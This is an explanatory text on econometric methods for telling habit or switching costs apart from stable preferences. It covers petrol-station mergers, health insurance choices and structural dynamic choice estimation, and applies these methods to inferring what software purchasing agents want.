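Inattention has a similar effect even without habits. *Bounded Attention and Attenuated Elasticities* (2026) analyses consumers who notice only part of each price change and otherwise rely on a default price. Their response to the actual price equals their underlying elasticity multiplied by the share of the change they notice. If they notice half of it, a standard analysis will find them half as price-sensitive as they would be with full attention. This result is theoretical, and it matters most for predicting what happens when prices become easier to see, such as after a new labelling rule.

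*Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) finds strong persistence in the soft drinks that 8,100 households bought in 2019, and suggests that habit, lasting tastes or both are important. But the data cover 47,933 purchases, only about six per household. In a record that short, a buyer who has a strong habit but no preference between drinks can easily look like one who strongly prefers a particular drink.

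### Petrol stations and a hypothetical merger

To predict how a merger will affect prices, a competition authority has to work out what customers want and why the firms charge what they do now. MacKay and Remer (2019), in *Consumer Inertia and Market Power*, examined both questions using data from Kentucky and Virginia. They had daily prices from almost six thousand petrol stations between September 2013 and September 2015, and each brand's weekly share of sales in each county, based on fleet drivers' fuel-card purchases.

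In MacKay and Remer's model, an estimated 60% of the drivers who buy from a brand one week become attached to it the next, on average. Attached drivers hardly respond to prices, but a brand that raises its price by 1% loses 7.7% of its unattached customers. Across both groups, the elasticity is −3.09. MacKay and Remer also fitted a *static* model, which treats each week as a fresh choice, to the same data and got −6.79.

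The static model therefore made drivers look too sensitive to price, the opposite of what happened with the simulated shoppers. A rough calculation suggests why. When a brand permanently raises its price by 1%, it first loses about 3% of its customers, nearly all of them unattached. But next week's attached drivers come from this week's customers, so the attached group shrinks too, and the total loss approaches 7.7%. The static estimate is much closer to this eventual loss than to the first week's loss. MacKay and Remer used changes in US crude oil production to isolate price movements that didn't result from changes in demand, and those movements probably last for many weeks. In the simulated grocery data, by contrast, prices varied independently from trip to trip.

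MacKay and Remer then used both models to predict the effect of a merger between two large petrol retailers. The model with inertia predicted an average price rise of 3.3%, and the static model predicted 5.9%. The merger was hypothetical, so nobody can check which forecast would have been closer.

The difference comes mainly from what each model assumes about the firms. If drivers form habits, a station has a reason to charge less than the price that would maximise this week's profit, because a customer it wins today may keep coming back. This reason remains after a merger. An analyst who ignores drivers' habits wrongly assumes that stations care only about this week's profit, and so attributes their low prices to fierce competition between brands. When a merger removes some of that competition, the analyst expects a large price rise.

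The 193 newly opened stations in the data behaved as if they were building up a group of regular customers. On average, their prices started about two cents a gallon below those of other stations in their county, and the difference gradually disappeared.

In a separate set of simulations, MacKay and Remer created 8,025 markets with three firms and inertial customers, merged two of the firms in each, and compared the true price rise with what an analyst using a static model would have predicted. On average, the predicted rise was about 9% larger than the true one, and in half of the markets the error was between 1% and 12%. The static model predicted too small a rise in about 5% of the markets. In some of these, the true rise was above 5% but the predicted rise was below 5%, so an authority that challenged only mergers with a predicted rise above 5% would have allowed them.

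In 60% of the simulated markets, the static model overestimated customers' price sensitivity and still predicted too large a price rise. Correcting its estimate of what customers want would therefore not have been enough to correct the forecast.

The figures for petrol prices come from the 2019 version of the study. A January 2024 revision of *Consumer Inertia and Market Power* still finds that static forecasts can differ meaningfully from those that allow for inertia. It also finds that prices can depend heavily on whether the merged firm keeps both brands or combines them. Remer reports that the *RAND Journal of Economics* has since accepted the paper under the title *Mergers in Markets with Consumer Inertia*.

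Part of what MacKay and Remer measure as inertia may be something else. After allowing for seasonal patterns and lasting differences between brands and counties, they attribute all the remaining week-to-week correlation in a brand's share to drivers' past purchases, so, as they acknowledge, their results are an upper limit on the effect of inertia. They also cannot tell from their data whether drivers enjoy returning to a familiar brand or stay only to avoid the nuisance of switching, because both kinds of driver would buy the same petrol at the same prices.

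## How can inertia be told apart from a stable preference?

A group of agents can look inertial even if none of them is. Suppose an observer has the order books of many purchasing agents. Half of them value supplier A at 80 dollars a week more than supplier B, and the other half value B more by the same amount. As in the two-supplier example, 40 dollars changes the log-odds of ordering from A by 1, so the value gaps are +2 and −2 in log-odds. The first half order from A in 88% of weeks and the second half in 12%.

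An agent that has just ordered from A probably belongs to the half that prefers A, so its next order is likely to go to A as well. The probability is

0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.119 = 0.790

After an order from B, the next one goes to B 79% of the time for the same reason. An observer who assumes all the agents are alike sees no overall preference and a strong tendency to repeat. The observer therefore infers a repetition bias of log(0.790/0.210) = 1.325, or 53 dollars, although the true bias is zero.

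*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) discusses this problem in research on accidents, employment and unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later. This may be because unemployment itself makes it harder to find a job, which economists call *state dependence*, or because some people had more trouble finding work all along, which is *unobserved heterogeneity*. The same problem would arise in a log that pools many runs of one language model if different operators had given the model different hidden instructions.

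### Does the order of the choices matter?

The choice before last helps distinguish inertia from a stable preference. The table compares the mixed group with a group of identical agents that have no preference and a real repetition bias of 1.325.

| | Mixed group, no inertia | Identical agents, real inertia |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A after A | 79% | 79% |
| Chance of A after A, A | 87% | 79% |
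| Chance of A after B, then A | 50% | 79% |
| AABB records for every ABAB record | 1 | 14 |

In the mixed group, a second order from A is further evidence that the agent prefers A, while one order from each supplier leaves the observer unable to tell which half the agent belongs to. In the identical group, only the last order affects the next one. But this test works only if inertia depends on a single past choice. If a choice trace builds up over many weeks, earlier orders will also affect the next one, even when all the agents are identical.

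The last row of the table is less sensitive to how long the inertia lasts. An agent with a fixed preference and no inertia chooses independently each week, so every sequence of two A's and two B's is equally likely. Inertia makes AABB more common than ABAB. The observer can check this by randomly shuffling each agent's orders and measuring repetition again. In the mixed group, A still follows A 79% of the time after shuffling. For the inertial agents, the figure drops to about 50% if the records are long.

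### Comparing each agent with itself

Economists use the same idea to measure inertia among agents with unknown preferences. If u is an agent's advantage for A and b its repetition bias, the odds of staying with A rather than leaving it are exp(u + b), and the odds of staying with B are exp(b − u). AABB contains one stay with A, one departure from A and one stay with B. ABAB contains two departures from A and one from B. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

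exp(u + b) × exp(b − u) = exp(2b)

The preference u cancels out of the ratio, so the observer can pool records from agents that prefer A, prefer B or are indifferent, and still recover b. This is a *fixed-effects* method, which allows each agent its own lasting preference and makes no assumption about how preferences vary across agents. It also doesn't matter why an agent was with A when the record began, because both sequences start there.

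The method needs at least four orders from each agent, and many records contribute nothing. AABB, ABAB and their mirror images make up only about 4% of four-order records in the mixed group. An agent that orders from A four times in a row may have a strong preference or a strong habit, and the method does not use its record.

Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, go a step further. Knowing b alone doesn't reveal how much the last choice matters in practice. With b = 2, having used A last week instead of B raises the chance of ordering from A by 74 percentage points if u is 0.5, but by less than 5 points if u is 5, because such an agent nearly always chooses A anyway. Aguirregabiria and Carro prove that the average of this effect over all the agents is

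[exp(2b) − 1] × (share of ABA records + share of BAB records)

where the shares are of all three-order records. The formula works because an agent's chance of making two quick changes equals its chance of leaving A times its chance of leaving B, and the effect of its last choice is exactly exp(2b) − 1 times that product. For the agent with u = 0.5 and b = 2, quick reversals make up 1.4% of records, and multiplying by 53.6 gives the 74 points. Economists had commonly believed that nobody could recover such averages without knowing how preferences vary across agents.

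The observer still doesn't learn what any particular agent wants, because the method cancels out each agent's preferences. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo point out in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) that forecasting behaviour under changed conditions generally requires the distribution of preferences too. Without further assumptions, a short record only limits what that distribution can be. An auditor can therefore use fixed effects to test for inertia before trusting an inferred objective, but needs a long record of the agent or an experiment on it to find the objective itself.

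### What the correction assumes

The cancellation depends on the choice rule being logit and on b being the same for every agent. If agents also differ in how inertial they are, the method no longer yields a single number. Aguirregabiria describes work by Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2022) that allows for such differences. They find that, without a randomised experiment, consumers' purchase records can only bound state dependence.

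Aguirregabiria and colleagues show that, if next week's situation depends only on this week's supplier, b can be recovered under the same conditions for forward-looking agents as for short-sighted ones. The future value of ordering from A is then the same whichever supplier the agent used last, so it cancels out along with u. Recovery is harder when the time since the last change also matters, as it would if the agent became more skilled at dealing with a supplier. Some effects of that kind can be recovered only for agents that don't look ahead.

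The main alternative to fixed effects is a *random-effects* model, which assumes a particular distribution of preferences, often just two or three types of agent. This gives the observer a basis for forecasts, but it creates an *initial conditions problem*. An agent that was already with A when the record began was probably there because it liked A. Suppose the observer of the mixed group knows that half the agents have a gap of +2 and half −2, but assumes that an agent's first order is unrelated to its preference. With two orders from each agent, the observer would infer a repetition bias of about 2.4, even though the agents have none. The observer who ignored the differences altogether made a smaller error, inferring a bias of 1.325.

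*State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019) studied this bias in models of brand choice. Aguirregabiria reports from a later version of the work that estimates from common random-effects models can be off by more than twice the true value, even with over three or four years of shopping history.

### Discounts and brand loyalty

A preference may also last for several weeks and then fade. If A's sales representative is in town for a month, the agent may buy from A throughout the visit without having any inertia. The order of its choices would still matter, so the fixed-effects method would wrongly indicate inertia.

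A temporary discount can reveal the difference. Suppose an agent with u = 0.5 and b = 2 used B last week, and A now takes 80 dollars off for one week. The chance that the agent orders from A rises from 18% to 62%. A week later, with the old price restored, the chance is still 64%, compared with 32% without the discount. An agent whose preference drifts would return to its usual behaviour as soon as the discount ended, because the discount doesn't affect whether the sales representative is in town.

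Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, tested these explanations on households' purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. Even when they let tastes vary very flexibly between households, households were more likely to buy a product they had bought before. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the order of each household's purchases, as it should if it came from past choices. They also found that persistent taste shocks didn't explain it.

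They then compared three reasons why a past purchase might affect later ones. Buying a brand may make a household like it more, which they call loyalty. The household may also keep buying it to avoid searching for alternatives, or because it has learned how good the brand is. The data fitted loyalty but not search or learning. This is more informative than finding inertia alone, but the purchases look the same whether loyalty is a real change in what the household values or only repetition. An observer inferring the household's objective should include loyalty in the reward only if it is a real change in values.

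### Newcomers and forced choices

Someone who has just joined a health insurance scheme has no previous plan to stay in. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, used a major change in the insurance that a large firm offered its employees. In LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), Handel describes comparing two groups of about 1,500 people with almost identical demographics. One group joined the firm in the year premiums rose and chose a plan at the new prices. The other had joined a year earlier, and many of them would stay in comprehensive insurance by default. The newcomers were much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance.

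Two such similar groups are unlikely to differ so much in their tastes, so the earlier group probably didn't value comprehensive cover as highly as its choices alone would suggest. Handel also fitted a model that separates inertia from health risk and risk aversion, and estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year in forgone savings. That figure depends on the model as well as the comparison, and it doesn't show why people stayed. They may not have noticed the new premiums, or may have thought that changing plans was too much trouble.

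Reducing inertia didn't necessarily improve the market. In Handel's model, better individual choices substantially increased *adverse selection*, in which people who expect high medical costs concentrate in the more generous plans and drive up those plans' prices.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *Little Learning, Large Inertia*, made a similar comparison in Switzerland, where basic health insurance is compulsory and benefits are standardised. Existing customers were 14 percentage points more likely than new ones to hold a *dominated* deductible, meaning that another available option would have been better whatever their medical costs. Older people showed more inertia, but Liu and Zou attribute this to their years in the market rather than their age. So comparing new customers with experienced ones measures inertia at a particular level of experience.

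Sometimes an outside event removes the default and forces everyone to choose again. *Suboptimal Employee Health Plan Choices* examines employees who had to pick a new plan because their insurer left the scheme. Only 10% moved to the plan that was financially best in every case. This was double the rate among employees who didn't have to choose again, but inertia can't explain why the other 90% chose a worse plan. Those who chose high-deductible plans knew more about how the plans worked, which suggests that ignorance played a part. Even after a forced choice, then, an observer needs to know whether the agent understands its options before treating the choice as a preference.

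### Repetition bias or switching cost?

These comparisons can't show whether changing supplier really costs the agent anything. For an agent that doesn't look ahead, a repetition bias of b dollars and a switching cost of c dollars produce the same choices whenever b = c. Adding 80 dollars to the old supplier's score has the same effect as subtracting 80 from the new one's. Either change raises the log-odds of staying with the old supplier by λc = 0.025 × 80 = 2.

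Anyone who wants to intervene needs to know whether the agent stays with A out of habit or because switching costs money. If B becomes better than A by 8 dollars a week, moving a merely habitual agent to B benefits it immediately. If the agent must spend 80 dollars testing B's parts, it needs ten weeks to recover that cost.

The agent's choices also don't determine the size of each switching cost. The fixed-effects method recovers only the sum of the cost of leaving A and the cost of leaving B, which is 160 dollars here. An agent that values the suppliers equally but pays 100 dollars to leave A and 60 to leave B behaves just like one that prefers A by 20 dollars and pays 80 each way. Researchers address this by fixing some of the costs in advance. Aguirregabiria and colleagues, for instance, set the cost of staying at zero. But concluding that the agent prefers A can still depend on assuming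 that the two switching costs are equal.

The table shows four explanations of one record in which the agent orders from A 92% of the time after ordering from A and 18% of the time after ordering from B. The third agent plans ahead, using softmax choice and a discount factor of 0.9. It values A partly because ordering from A this week will save it a switch later, so a smaller weekly advantage is enough to explain its orders. The percentages in the last three columns are predicted shares for A.

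| Explanation | A's weekly advantage | After B, if B closes next week | First order, no history | After B, once switching is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition bias of $80 | $20 | 18% | 62% | 18% |
| Switching cost of $80, no looking ahead | $20 | 18% | 62% | 62% |
| Switching cost of $80, looks ahead | $6 | 49% | 62% | 54% |
| $100 to leave A, $60 to leave B, no looking ahead | $0 | 18% | 50% | 50% |

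Suppose B announces that it will close next week. An agent that plans ahead and has a real switching cost knows it will have to move to A soon anyway, so it has little reason to wait, and it orders from A this week 49% of the time instead of 18%. Moving early is good evidence of a real switching cost, but failing to do so is much weaker evidence of a repetition bias, because the agent may have a switching cost but ignore the future, or it may not have read the announcement. Aguirregabiria notes that Kong and colleagues also use foresight. In their model, forward-looking consumers' responses to switching costs can provide enough information to identify the discount factor and the reward together.

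Changing the agent's horizon gives weaker evidence. On the last order of a contract, the forward-looking agent has no future switches to avoid, so its chance of ordering from A after an order from B falls from 18% to 14%, while a habitual agent's chance stays at 18%. An observer would need several hundred final orders to detect the difference reliably.

Direct evidence about costs is often easier to get. The observer can ask whether B's parts really need testing and what the tests cost. Better still, someone can remove the need for the tests and see whether the agent becomes more willing to change. Paying the agent 80 dollars each time it switches would not help, because if the agent doesn't look ahead, the payment would offset an 80-dollar bias just as well as an 80-dollar cost.

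### Experiments on a software agent

Aguirregabiria and Carro explain their average effect with a thought experiment about firms entering and leaving a market. A researcher randomly assigns half the firms to be active and half to be inactive, then compares how many in each group are active one period later. Real firms would need very large subsidies to take part. An observer who can copy a software agent's complete state needs only to make many copies and change the last order in half of their records from A to B.

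All the copies have the same preferences, which removes the problem of unobserved heterogeneity. If the bias toward each supplier is the same size, u is the average of the two groups' log-odds of A, and b is half the difference between them. For the agent with u = 0.5 and b = 2, the standard error of u would be about 0.11, or 5 dollars a week, with 400 copies in each group.

The two records must otherwise contain the same information. If one shows only A's invoice and the other only B's, the copies will have seen different prices, so the comparison will mix inertia with learning. Rewriting an agent's history can also produce a record that the agent would never have created. Menon and colleagues did this deliberately by having newer models continue GPT-4o mini's record, but their result partly reflects how those models react to another agent's mistakes.

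Restarting the agent without its history is simpler, and it can separate the last explanation in the table from the others. But first choices have their own biases. In the bandit study by Wang and colleagues, for example, the language models tended to start with planet X. An observer should therefore restart the agent many times and swap the order and names of the options, so that a habit of choosing whatever comes first in the prompt isn't mistaken for a preference.

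How much of this can be done depends on access. A customer who can only send requests to a hosted agent may be able to change the quoted prices, make one supplier unavailable or announce a future closure, but may be unable to edit the agent's record. A new session may not erase everything either, because the agent may keep notes in a file or the ordering system may have saved A as the default supplier. The company that runs the agent can usually inspect and reset these, and can run the copies in a simulated market where no real orders go out. An outside auditor with only the logs has to rely on the methods economists use for people: comparing sequences such as AABB and ABAB, and looking for price changes, supply failures or newly installed agents that happen to provide the right comparison.

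## How do structural methods estimate objectives and inertia together?

A structural model treats inertia as part of the agent's decision problem and estimates it along with everything else the agent cares about. Economists usually model inertia as a switching cost, which the agent takes into account when it plans ahead. The example of the purchasing agent and its two suppliers illustrates this, except that the agent now looks ahead with a discount factor of 0.9.

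Suppose the observer has 1,000 weekly orders. After a week with A, the agent ordered from A 652 times and from B 54 times. After a week with B, it ordered from A 54 times and from B 240 times.

### From the order book to an estimate

The observer begins by putting the previous action into the state. If prices and stock stay the same, the state x is simply the supplier the agent used last. The reward then needs a term for A's weekly advantage, u, and a term for the switching cost, c:

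r(x, a) = u·1(a = A) − c·1(a ≠ x)

This formula depends on assumptions made by the observer. With two states and two actions, the record is two numbers short of determining the rewards, so the observer has to impose two restrictions. Here, the observer assumes that repeating an order from B is worth zero and that switching costs the same in both directions. The observer also fixes the discount factor at 0.9 and the precision at 0.025 per dollar, so 40 dollars changes the log-odds of a choice by 1. The observer could instead have estimated the precision from responses to past one-week discounts.

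The model also needs transition probabilities. In this example they are obvious, because this week's supplier becomes next week's "supplier used last". If prices or stock changed over time, the observer would estimate from the data how they change and assume that the agent expects the same pattern.

For any trial values of u and c, the observer can now solve the soft Bellman equation and work out how likely each order was. Adding up the logarithms gives the log-likelihood:

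log L(u, c) = Σ log π(aₜ | xₜ; u, c)

A natural starting guess for the search is u = 20 dollars and c = 80 dollars, which would fit these orders if the agent never looked ahead. A forward-looking agent with those rewards would order from A too often, 97% of the time after using A and 35% of the time after using B, because it also values A for making next week's order from A cheaper. The log-likelihood is −367 at this guess and about −331 where the search ends, with u at 6 dollars and c at 80 dollars. The standard errors are roughly 1.50 dollars for u and 4 dollars for c.

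The observer then tests the estimated model on weeks kept out of the estimation. On these new orders from the same agent, its average log loss would be about 0.33, against 0.61 for a model that leaves the last supplier out of the state, so the last supplier clearly matters. However, a model with a repetition bias of 80 dollars and a preference for A of 20 dollars also scores 0.33, because it gives every order the same probability as the estimated model does. Held-out weeks can distinguish these two models only if something changed during those weeks that affects their predictions differently. The field experiments mentioned earlier are therefore a tougher test, because the treated group faced conditions that the control group never did.

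### Why the observer has to solve the model again

Suppose B permanently cuts its price by 20 dollars a week, and the agent last used A. An observer who reuses the old policy will forecast a 92% probability that the agent orders from A, as before. To get the structural forecast, the observer subtracts 20 from u, keeps c and the discount factor unchanged, and solves the model again, which gives 73%.

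If B cuts its price for one week only, the forecast is 88%. Paying 80 dollars to switch makes little sense for a single saving of 20 dollars, but more sense if the saving recurs every week. The same price on the same day therefore produces two different responses. No fixed adjustment to the old policy can give both, because that policy already contains the agent's expectations about old prices. Rawat and Rust trace this argument for structural models to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that they predict the effects of new government policies better than summaries of past behaviour do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the agent's policy as a by-product of recovering the agent's preferences and how the environment works.

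### Three ways to estimate the model

Rust's method for the bus engines, the *nested fixed point* algorithm, works as just described. *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (O'Briant, 2024) describes it as two loops. The outer loop searches for the parameters that make the data most likely. For each guess, the inner loop solves the whole decision problem and returns the choice probabilities. If the model is correct, no other method is more precise in large samples.

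The inner loop takes a lot of computation. According to Rawat and Rust, each step of the fast method for solving it takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states, unless the problem has some special structure. Inertia adds to the computation because the states must also record past choices. With five suppliers, recording the last one chosen multiplies the number of states by 5 and the work per step by 125. Recording the last two multiplies the work by more than 15,000. A choice trace that fades gradually can take any value between 0 and 1, so the observer would have to approximate it on a grid.

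Hotz and Miller (1993) avoided the inner loop by using *conditional choice probabilities* (CCPs), the frequencies of each action in each state. The observer measures these first, then uses them to predict what the agent will do in future weeks, instead of deriving its future behaviour again for each new guess at the reward.

With the 1,000 orders above, and with u and c in units of 40 dollars, the calculation gives

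log-odds of A after A = 3.0u + 1.29c − 0.56

log-odds of A after B = 3.0u − 0.71c − 0.56

The 3.0 is the number of extra orders from A that result from choosing A instead of B this week, counting this week's order in full and later ones at a discount. It exceeds 1 because the agent tends to repeat its last choice. If the agent last used A, choosing A again avoids one switch now and 0.29 of a switch later, which gives the 1.29. If it last used B, choosing A requires one switch now but avoids 0.29 of a switch later, which gives the 0.71. The last term corrects for the private shocks that will affect the agent's future choices.

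In the record, the two log-odds are 2.49 and −1.49. Solving the equations gives u = 0.16 and c = 1.99, or 6 dollars and 80 dollars, as before. The observer had to solve only three sets of linear equations, once each: one for orders from A, one for switches and one for the correction.

The weakness of this method is that it needs enough observations of each state. If the agent has been in some state only three times, the frequencies there are mostly noise, and the noise spreads to the estimates for all the other states. Rawat and Rust therefore rate the method as less precise than the nested fixed point method.

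Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) proposed *nested pseudo-likelihood*, which repeats the two steps. The observer estimates the reward from the counted frequencies, uses the estimated reward to calculate better choice probabilities, and estimates the reward again from those. In the supplier example, an observer could even start by assuming that the agent will choose future suppliers by tossing a coin. The future then has no bearing on this week's order, so the first estimate of u is 20 dollars. The second estimate and all later ones are 6 dollars.

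When this process converges, it gives the same answer as the nested fixed point would from the same choices. Rawat and Rust describe it as faster than the nested fixed point and equally precise, and as slower but more precise than the two-step method. They also mention newer shortcuts. Oğuz and Bray (2026) report a method that removes the inner loop and speeds up estimation by up to a thousand times. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) learn the discounted totals directly from recorded transitions, so the observer needs no model of how prices or stock change.

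### The same shortcut in inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy IRL has the same slow inner loop, because it solves the soft Bellman equation every time it adjusts the weights. Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, replaced this loop with the method of Hotz and Miller. Their algorithm counts the expert's actions in each state and inverts one large matrix that describes which states the expert's policy leads to. After that, evaluating each new set of weights takes only some multiplication.

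The new method was faster than maximum-entropy IRL in tests on simulated agents moving around a grid. On a 32-by-32 grid, 50 rounds of adjustment took 271 seconds instead of 584. On a 128-by-128 grid, they took 52 minutes instead of more than four hours. In a harder task, with a neural network for the reward, the new method was up to nearly six times as fast. Its advantage also grew with the discount factor, because a more patient agent's problem takes longer to solve, and this hardly affected the new method's running time.

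The tradeoff was that the two-step version needed more demonstrations. In the neural-network task, it matched the expert after about 40, compared with about 20 for maximum-entropy IRL. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a language-model agent that can play thousands of games overnight. It probably isn't for an agent with one year of weekly orders, and with so few states the nested fixed point would finish almost at once anyway.

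O'Briant tested the nested fixed point against Abbeel and Ng's older method of matching feature totals, on grids of 25 squares. The older method was slightly less accurate but ran up to 27 times faster. It worked properly only after O'Briant changed its account of randomness. In the original, the agent usually chooses the best action and otherwise picks at random. Mistakes are then equally common however much better the best action is, so an observer can't infer that gap from their frequency. With private shocks to the value of each action, mistakes are more common when the best actions are close in value, so their frequency helps the observer estimate the gap.

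### Agents of several types

With many agents, the observer has to allow for lasting differences between them, or those differences will show up in the model as a switching cost. Arcidiacono and Miller (2007), in *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, noted a common perception that the two-step method could not account for such differences. The method requires the observer to count actions in each state, but the observer cannot see an agent's type, which is part of the state.

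The published version, Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity*, solves the problem with a standard statistical tool, the expectation–maximisation algorithm. It alternates between guessing the types and estimating the model:

- Given current estimates for each type, calculate the probability that each agent belongs to it, using the agent's whole record.
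- Count the actions again for each type, with every agent counting in proportion to that probability, and re-estimate the rewards.

The observer repeats this until the estimates settle. In the mixed group from earlier, half the agents order from A in 88% of weeks and half in 12%. Each order from A multiplies the odds that an agent prefers A by 7.4, and each order from B divides them by 7.4. An agent with the record A, A, B therefore has an 88% probability of preferring A. In the next count, it counts as 0.88 of an agent that prefers A and 0.12 of an agent that prefers B.

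An agent's type can also change over time, following a Markov chain. This would cover the case of the visiting sales representative, whose month in town made the agent temporarily prefer A without making it inertial. Arcidiacono and Miller also identify a class of problems in which the difference in future value depends on only a few choice probabilities, so calculating it takes little computation. In their simulations, the method was fast and its estimates were precise.

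The observer still has to choose the number of types. The initial conditions problem also remains. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* lists it among the difficulties these models share with other discrete choice models.

### Confidence intervals for flexible rewards

The observer in the supplier example assumed that the reward has two parameters. If the true reward has a different form, the standard errors of 1.50 and 4 dollars are of little use. Neural networks and similar tools allow the reward to take almost any form, but they usually don't provide valid confidence intervals. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) provide such intervals for many quantities that depend on the reward.

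Structural methods start from the log-policy reward, log π(a|s), which failed badly when A moved its depot. This reward differs from the true reward only by potential shaping. In an unchanged environment, shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so the difference in value between two policies is correct even though the individual values are wrong.

Suppose a manager wants to know how much better off the agent would be if it always ordered from A instead of carrying on as it does now, starting from a week in which A was its last supplier. Under the log-policy reward, the choice frequencies alone determine the gain. It is 93 dollars in total after discounting, leaving out any private shocks. The fitted model with u = 6 and c = 80 gives the same figure.

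With two states, counting is accurate enough. With thousands, the observer would estimate the policy with a flexible method, which smooths over details in ways that bias the answer. Van der Laan and colleagues remove the main part of this bias with a correction calculated from how far the recorded actions and transitions depart from the estimated ones. The remaining bias depends on products of estimation errors, and two errors of about 10% have a product of about 1%. That is small enough for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid in large samples. For the 1,000 orders, the 95% interval would run from about 82 to 104 dollars.

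The same approach gives an interval for how much an agent would gain or lose if it could no longer use some of its options and chose afresh among the rest. But it assumes that the discount factor is known and that the agent takes every action in every state with at least some minimum probability. An agent that almost never switches nearly violates the second assumption. The guarantees are mathematical and have not yet been demonstrated on real agents, and they hold only if the agent chooses by softmax.

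### Forecasts that survive an unknown reward

Some forecasts are the same under every reward that fits the data, so the observer can make them without knowing which reward is true. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which forecasts these are.

The supplier model assumed that switching costs the same in both directions, which, as before, can't be confirmed from the orders. The agent's behaviour stays exactly the same if the cost of leaving A rises by some amount, the cost of leaving B falls by the same amount, and A's weekly advantage falls by a tenth of that amount (one minus the discount factor). For example, an agent that sees no difference between the suppliers but pays 144 dollars to leave A and 16 to leave B would have produced the same order book. The table shows each agent's probability of leaving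 A in a given week.

| Situation | A better by $6, $80 to switch either way | No preference, $144 to leave A, $16 to leave B |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 8% | 8% |
| B pays $40 towards each switch from A | 15% | 15% |
| B pays half the cost of each switch from A | 15% | 23% |

The observer can forecast the effect of a 40-dollar payment, because it adds a known amount to the payoff of a known action. But forecasting the effect of halving an unknown cost requires an assumption that the observer can't test with the data, because the size of the reduction is also unknown.

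Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Forecasts of behaviour are safe when the change adds a specified amount to the reward or removes an option. If removing an option also removes some states, as can happen when the state records past actions, an extra condition applies. For most other changes to the reward, forecasts are safe only in special cases, which the observer has to check against the data. Forecasts for a changed environment generally aren't safe either, unless the observer can justify a particular form for the reward. The observer may also be able to predict how the agent will behave without being able to predict how the change will affect its welfare.

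One example involves firms that enter and leave a market. Researchers rarely have data on all the costs involved, so they usually set one to zero. If they set the fixed cost of operating to zero, the business looks very profitable. The model can then account for firms staying out only with a high estimate of the entry cost, and for firms leaving only with a high estimate of what their assets sell for. The model still fits the data perfectly. But when researchers simulate a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs, the inflated entry cost inflates the subsidy too, and the model predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it. If researchers set the resale value to zero instead, the forecast can even go in the wrong direction.

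Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same problem in data on American farmland. Scott (2013) had modelled how landowners decide whether to plant crops, including the costs of changing a field's use, and had set some of those costs to zero for lack of better information. The new study added data on farmland sale prices, which reflect what owners expect to earn from the land, and used them to test and reject the assumption of zero costs. The corrected model and the original still gave identical forecasts of how land use would respond in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. But for a rise in the cost of replanting crops, such as a fertiliser tax might cause, one model predicted that owners would plant more and the other that they would plant less.

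When a forecast depends on the unknown part of the reward, the observer may still be able to give a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop methods for finding such ranges in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, since only a narrow set of forecasts has a single answer.

### If the habit isn't a cost

All these methods assume that the agent plans well, given its objectives and switching costs. If its inertia instead comes from a bias toward repeating past actions, the model can represent that bias only as part of the reward.

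Suppose the 1,000 orders came from an agent that values A at 20 dollars a week more than B, pays nothing to switch, and has a repetition bias of 80 dollars. The structural model fits its orders perfectly, with u = 6 and c = 80. The table compares what the model implies with the truth. In the first two rows, B permanently cuts its price by 20 dollars. In the other rows, nothing changes.

| | Switching-cost model | Habitual agent |
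|---|---|---|
| Next order from A, after a week with A | 73% | 88% |
| A's share in the long run | 15% | 50% |
| Weekly loss from switching | $8.60 | $0 |
| Total gain from always ordering from A | $93 | $46 |

After the price cut, the habitual agent has no reason to prefer either supplier, so in the long run it divides its orders evenly, but the model predicts that it will leave A almost entirely. The model also implies that making switching free would save the agent at least 8.60 dollars a week, although switching is already free. The gain of 46 dollars is far outside the confidence interval of 82 to 104, because the interval accounts for sampling error and an unknown reward, but not for a choice rule that favours something the agent doesn't value.

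An agent's wrong beliefs can cause a similar error. An agent with a real switching cost of 80 dollars would also order from A 88% of the time if it thought B's price cut would last only a week. Methods that avoid modelling the transitions have the same problem. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations, because they treat the transitions in the data as the ones the agent expected.

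The best reply is to include both kinds of inertia in the model and estimate them from the data. The switching cost c goes into the reward and therefore into Q, while the bias b stays in the choice rule as a bonus to the last supplier. From the old orders, an observer can learn only that b and c add up to 80 dollars. A permanent price cut helps separate them, because an agent that plans ahead responds more strongly if its inertia is a cost. After a cut of 20 dollars, an agent that last used A orders from A again 88% of the time if its inertia is all habit, 84% if it is half habit and half cost, and 73% if it is all cost. This assumes that the agent doesn't foresee its own bias. With 100 copies of a software agent, an observer could tell pure habit from pure cost with an error rate of about one in forty. Telling pure habit from an even mixture with the same error rate would take about 1,000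 copies.

The copies also have to believe that the price cut is permanent, so the observer should put the new price in a long-term contract, or at least ask the agent how long it expects the price to last. Otherwise the observer can't tell a strong habit from a short-sighted forecast.

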